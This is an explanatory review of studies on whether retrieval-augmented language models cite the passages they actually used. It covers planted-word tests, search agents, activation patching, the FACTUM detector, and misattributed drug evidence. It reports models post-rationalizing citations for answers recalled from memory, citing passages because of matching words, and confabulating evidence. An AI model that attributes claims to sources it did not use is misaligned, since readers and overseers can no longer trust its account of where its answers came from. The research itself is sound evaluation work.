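Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on about 500 questions from each of four collections, with five retrieved passages per question. They instructed the model to use only those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The summary had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

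A simple rule chose the words to plant: the four consecutive words of the claim with the most characters. After the rerun, a program found the sentence most similar to the original claim and checked whether it cited the altered passage. The attributable rate is the part of the result that the planted words caused:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

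In the main test, the researchers added the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The second term, how often the model cites the passage without the planted words, is then zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model gives its original answer again because it always picks the most probable token. When the researchers swapped in a passage from another question, they had to measure the second term, and the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 tests.

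The control made the biggest difference when the words went into a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. Counting a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer gave rates of 79% to 90%:

| Question set | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, no words planted | Difference in points | Difference for the matching sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 | +13.0 |
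| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 | +13.0 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 | +19.7 |
| *RAGTruth* | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 | +10.6 |

The high rates are an artefact of selecting passages that the answer already cited. The rate without planted words therefore had to be 100%, and planting could only lower it, for example when the altered prompt led the model to write a different answer. Counting only citations on the matching sentence shows an effect, although only *RAGTruth* has enough questions for a reliable estimate. This artefact does not affect the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the planted statement.

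### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. These are the attributable rates in the main test, with 95% intervals for the base model:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
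| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| *RAGTruth* | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In the base model, planted words moved about one citation in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but only one in 35 on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth passages are web text instead of Wikipedia articles, and the answers are longer. The experiment doesn't show whether either difference explains the lower rate.

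Training did not measurably improve the agents' citations. It rewarded final answers that matched a reference and, for R-Search, also steps in the search. It did not reward any agent for citing the right passage, so it did not directly encourage a change in how they cite.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the base model showed a statistically significant change, a 3.0-point decline for R-Search on *RAGTruth*. A larger decline is also possible in some comparisons, such as Search-R1 on QAMPARI, where the 95% interval runs from 0.5 points better to 9.7 points worse.

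The test also differed from the agents' normal use, since they received fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions and the base model declined 37%, so the two models' rates are based on partly different sets of questions.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves, it shows that matching words affected which passage the model cited, but not that the original claim came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's role from the passage about him and then chosen which passage to cite based on similar wording.

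Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that models may instead cite a passage containing the planted words because they were told to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this applied. This explanation is most plausible for short claims. If all four words of "LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients" were planted in the FENWICK passage, that passage would state the whole claim, and citing it would be correct. The planted words also always went at the end of the passage, where Zhou and colleagues found that a false answer had a stronger effect when the prompt told models to trust the documents.

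A citation that stays in place isn't proof of faithfulness either, because the model may have recalled the claim and still cite the original passage. A researcher could learn more by running two tests on the same claim, one that changes 412 to 398 in the LARKMOOR passage and one that plants words from the original answer in another passage:

| Answer after the edit | Citation after planting | Likely explanation |
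|---|---|---|
| 398 | Stays | The model copies the number, and matching words don't easily mislead its citation |
| 398 | Moves | The model copies the number but relies on matching words to choose a citation |
| 412 | Stays | The model recalls the number, so the citation is unfaithful even though it didn't move |
| 412 | Moves | The model recalls the number and relies on matching words to choose a citation |

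Neither study combined the tests in this way. Abbas and colleagues ran the editing test on the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 8.2% of the claims they could classify kept the original value. That is close to some of the planting rates, but the studies used different questions and prompts, and the two tests may well identify different claims.

As in ClashEval, the size of the edit also matters. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of claims kept the original value, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. An early version of their test changed the passages' text but not their titles, so the model could copy the year 2016 from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to have recalled it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

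A third way to test whether cited material was used is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) did this with AI agents that search a graph of linked facts. The answers often changed and accuracy fell substantially, so the cited material mattered. But the agents still answered correctly in more than 30% of cases, perhaps using memory or parts of the graph they had not cited.

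### Recalled claims also carry citations

The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested rarely left out the citation when they answered from memory. They cited a passage for 89% to 100% of recalled claims, compared with 93% to 98% of borrowed ones.

Standard entailment checkers could not tell the two kinds of claim apart either. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with the answer. This explanation works for ordinary prompts, where memory and passage agree, but less well for the edited passages, which no longer contained the recalled value. A good checker should have detected that mismatch, so the failure there also suggests that the checkers overlook changed numbers.

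The best of the ten methods compared measured how much the passages changed the model's prediction of the exact token in dispute. On average, it ranked a recalled claim above a borrowed one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 65% for claims that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without the passages. The method mostly detects whether a model can produce a claim without the passages, not whether it used them. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged as recalled were in fact recalled.

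### How a model decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B that lead it to cite. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated one. For example, the question might be about the capital of Uganda and the relevant document might read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

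They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. They measured the model's preference *D* for starting a citation over ending the sentence, which is the score of an opening bracket minus the score of a period:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the copied values fully restore the preference for citing.

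The internal state at "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. This state seems to record whether the name also appears in the document. The state at the answer was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may use name matching to determine whether to cite, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

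Their experiment can't fully distinguish name matching from a real check of relevance, because only the relevant documents mentioned the subject of the question. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would have been a better test. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the two parallel processes remain a hypothesis.

### FACTUM: detecting false citations

Dassen and colleagues' FACTUM system uses a model's internal signals to detect citations that the cited document doesn't support. In their illustration, the model gives a standard dose of 100 mg, which appears in document 1, but cites document 2, which lists 10 mg.

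FACTUM calculates four scores when the model writes the number of a source:

- how closely the hidden state matches the source text that the attention heads attend to
- how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which may help the model combine information
- how large the feed-forward layers' updates are
- how far the attention and feed-forward updates point in the same direction, measured by their cosine similarity

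The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its claim. On the 8-billion-parameter model's citations, FACTUM would rate a false citation as more likely to be false than a correct one 73.7% of the time. ReDeEP's scores would do so 53.6% of the time with the same type of classifier and 61.3% with the classifier that worked best for them. A simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text would do so 67.0% of the time.

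FACTUM caught 68.8% of that model's false citations, but about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were not false. A flagged citation was still more likely to be false than the average citation (33.4% compared with about 19%).

Dassen and colleagues also suggest that the two kinds of update reinforce each other in the smaller model but contribute different information in the larger one. The evidence is mixed, because correct citations in the larger model had lower alignment in the features chosen for the best classifier but higher alignment in those chosen for the other two.

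FACTUM is trained on labels that record only whether a document supports a claim. It therefore isn't designed to detect when a model recalls the figure 412 from memory and cites a passage that also states it.

### Citing evidence about the wrong drug

A model can also use the passage it cites and still mislead the reader, for example by reporting FENWICK's hazard ratio as LARKMOOR's. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied this error in medical RAG systems by counting answers that presented evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question.

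A controlled experiment tested 13 models under varying conditions. Under the hardest, error rates ranged from 8% to 87%. Models with extra medical training had error rates as high as 86.7%, so this training did not reliably prevent errors.

When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped misattributing evidence, which is unsurprising because there was little left to misattribute. All the remaining failures were confabulations, so some models made up evidence when they had none to borrow.

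Errors were less common in ordinary use. In a working RAG system, Caruzzo and colleagues found misattributed evidence for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because searches for a new drug return more documents about older, similar ones.

According to Caruzzo and colleagues, existing checks miss these errors because each claim comes from a real document. Even a strict entailment check could miss the error if the answer names LARKMOOR once and later says only that "the trial found a hazard ratio of 0.81 [2]", because passage 2 describes a trial with that result. They instead checked whether the cited evidence concerned the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, this check found 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97.0% of its flags were correct.
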